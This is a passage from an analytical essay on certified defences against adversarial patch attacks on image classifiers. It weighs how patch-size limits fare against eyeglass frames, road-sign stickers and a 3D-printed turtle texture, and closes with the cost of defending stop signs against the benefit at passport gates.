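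A limit on the total number of altered pixels would cover any number of stickers, anywhere in the picture. Chiang and colleagues also tried this, and certified 25.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes to any 10 pixels, about 1% of each picture.

In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) divide the picture into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker alter up to $k$ groups, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the $l_2$ size of the change in each. Trying every choice of groups would take too long, so they check a larger but easier set of changes, in which only the sum of these sizes over all groups must stay below $k\epsilon$. On an adversarially trained network for digits, they verified 91% of pictures, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. But the limit $\epsilon$ brings back the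 restriction that patches were meant to remove, and an attacker with black and white stickers can exceed it unless it is very large.

Certified defences' assumptions about patch size are as weak as their assumptions about the number of patches. The two printed bars that fooled newer sign classifiers covered about 19% of the sign. Even if the sign filled only half of the picture, the bars would cover nearly 10% of the pixels, four times what Saxena and colleagues allow.

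### Frames that span the face

Printed eyeglass frames change only about 6.5% of the face picture, but they stretch from one side of the face to the other. If they span 180 by 60 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the rectangle around them covers 21.5% of it. PatchCleanser's formulas then give masks of 187 by 87 pixels, and two of these can hide 65% of the picture. A classifier is very unlikely to recognise everybody from the remaining 35%.

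Long shapes are hard to certify against, even when they are small. Xiang and colleagues also certified images against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, from a square to a thin line across the whole image. Six mask shapes are enough to cover all of these rectangles, but the certified share on ImageNet fell from 68.2% for squares alone to 49.8%.

A defender who knows the outline of the frames can do much better. Face-recognition programs align the face first, so the frames always end up in nearly the same place. The defender can blank out that area, plus a small margin, in every picture and train the network to recognise people without it. The proof is then immediate, because the pixels of the frames never reach the classifier. But the proof does not cover the alignment step, which runs on the picture with the glasses visible and might place the face wrongly as a result.

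The attacker can respond by wearing something else. One of the wearers in 2016 already needed larger frames, and later attacks used hats, bandages and face masks. If a defender blanks out everywhere people ordinarily wear something, little of the face is left to recognise.

### A texture over the whole object

A limit on patch size isn't useful for the 3D-printed turtle, because its adversarial texture covers everything the camera sees of it. A mask that covers the texture also hides the turtle and leaves only the table it stands on, so the classifier could only label the image "turtle" based on the background.

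In photographs, too, some predictions may be certifiable against large patches because they depend little on the object itself. Xiang and colleagues certified 20.5% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering a quarter of the picture. Some of these pictures presumably show an object that fills the frame, but in others the network may be able to identify the object from its surroundings.

Certificates over camera position don't help here either, because the exact formulas work for flat scenes, and a turtle shows new parts of its surface as it turns. They also assume the original texture, which is the only thing Athalye and colleagues changed. A defender could instead limit how much each surface colour may change, but that would again cover only small pixel changes, and the turtle's were large enough to see.

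### Real security or an easier question

A patch certificate gives security against the attacks it describes, whether the patch shows words, an advertisement, optimised noise or a design that nobody has thought of yet. An attacker gains nothing by studying the defence. No collection of tests can provide the same assurance. The certificate also removes most of the need for human judgement, since it applies regardless of what the sticker shows.

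But the size limit is still a guess about what people would notice. All three attacks tested whether someone can fool the system with things that people accept as ordinary. They meet that condition, but none of them stays within a single small square. Certifying a system against one small square is an easier problem than showing that it resists attacks like these.

The defence of Saxena and colleagues lowers accuracy on unaltered signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, but raises it from 76.6% to 85.7% on signs with the patches they tested. By Goodfellow's rule, if all errors do equal harm, the defence is worth using only if at least 38% of signs carry such a patch. If a better attack could reduce the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the defence's guaranteed accuracy of 60.0% would lower that threshold to about 8%, which is still far more attacked signs than any road is likely to have.

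The case for certificates is stronger in places where somebody enforces the limit on patch size, such as a passport gate, than for stop signs, which nobody inspects before each car arrives. Gate staff can make every traveller take off hats, glasses and masks before facing the camera, which leaves an attacker with little more than a plaster on the cheek. A proof for patches of that size covers most of what the attacker can still do.
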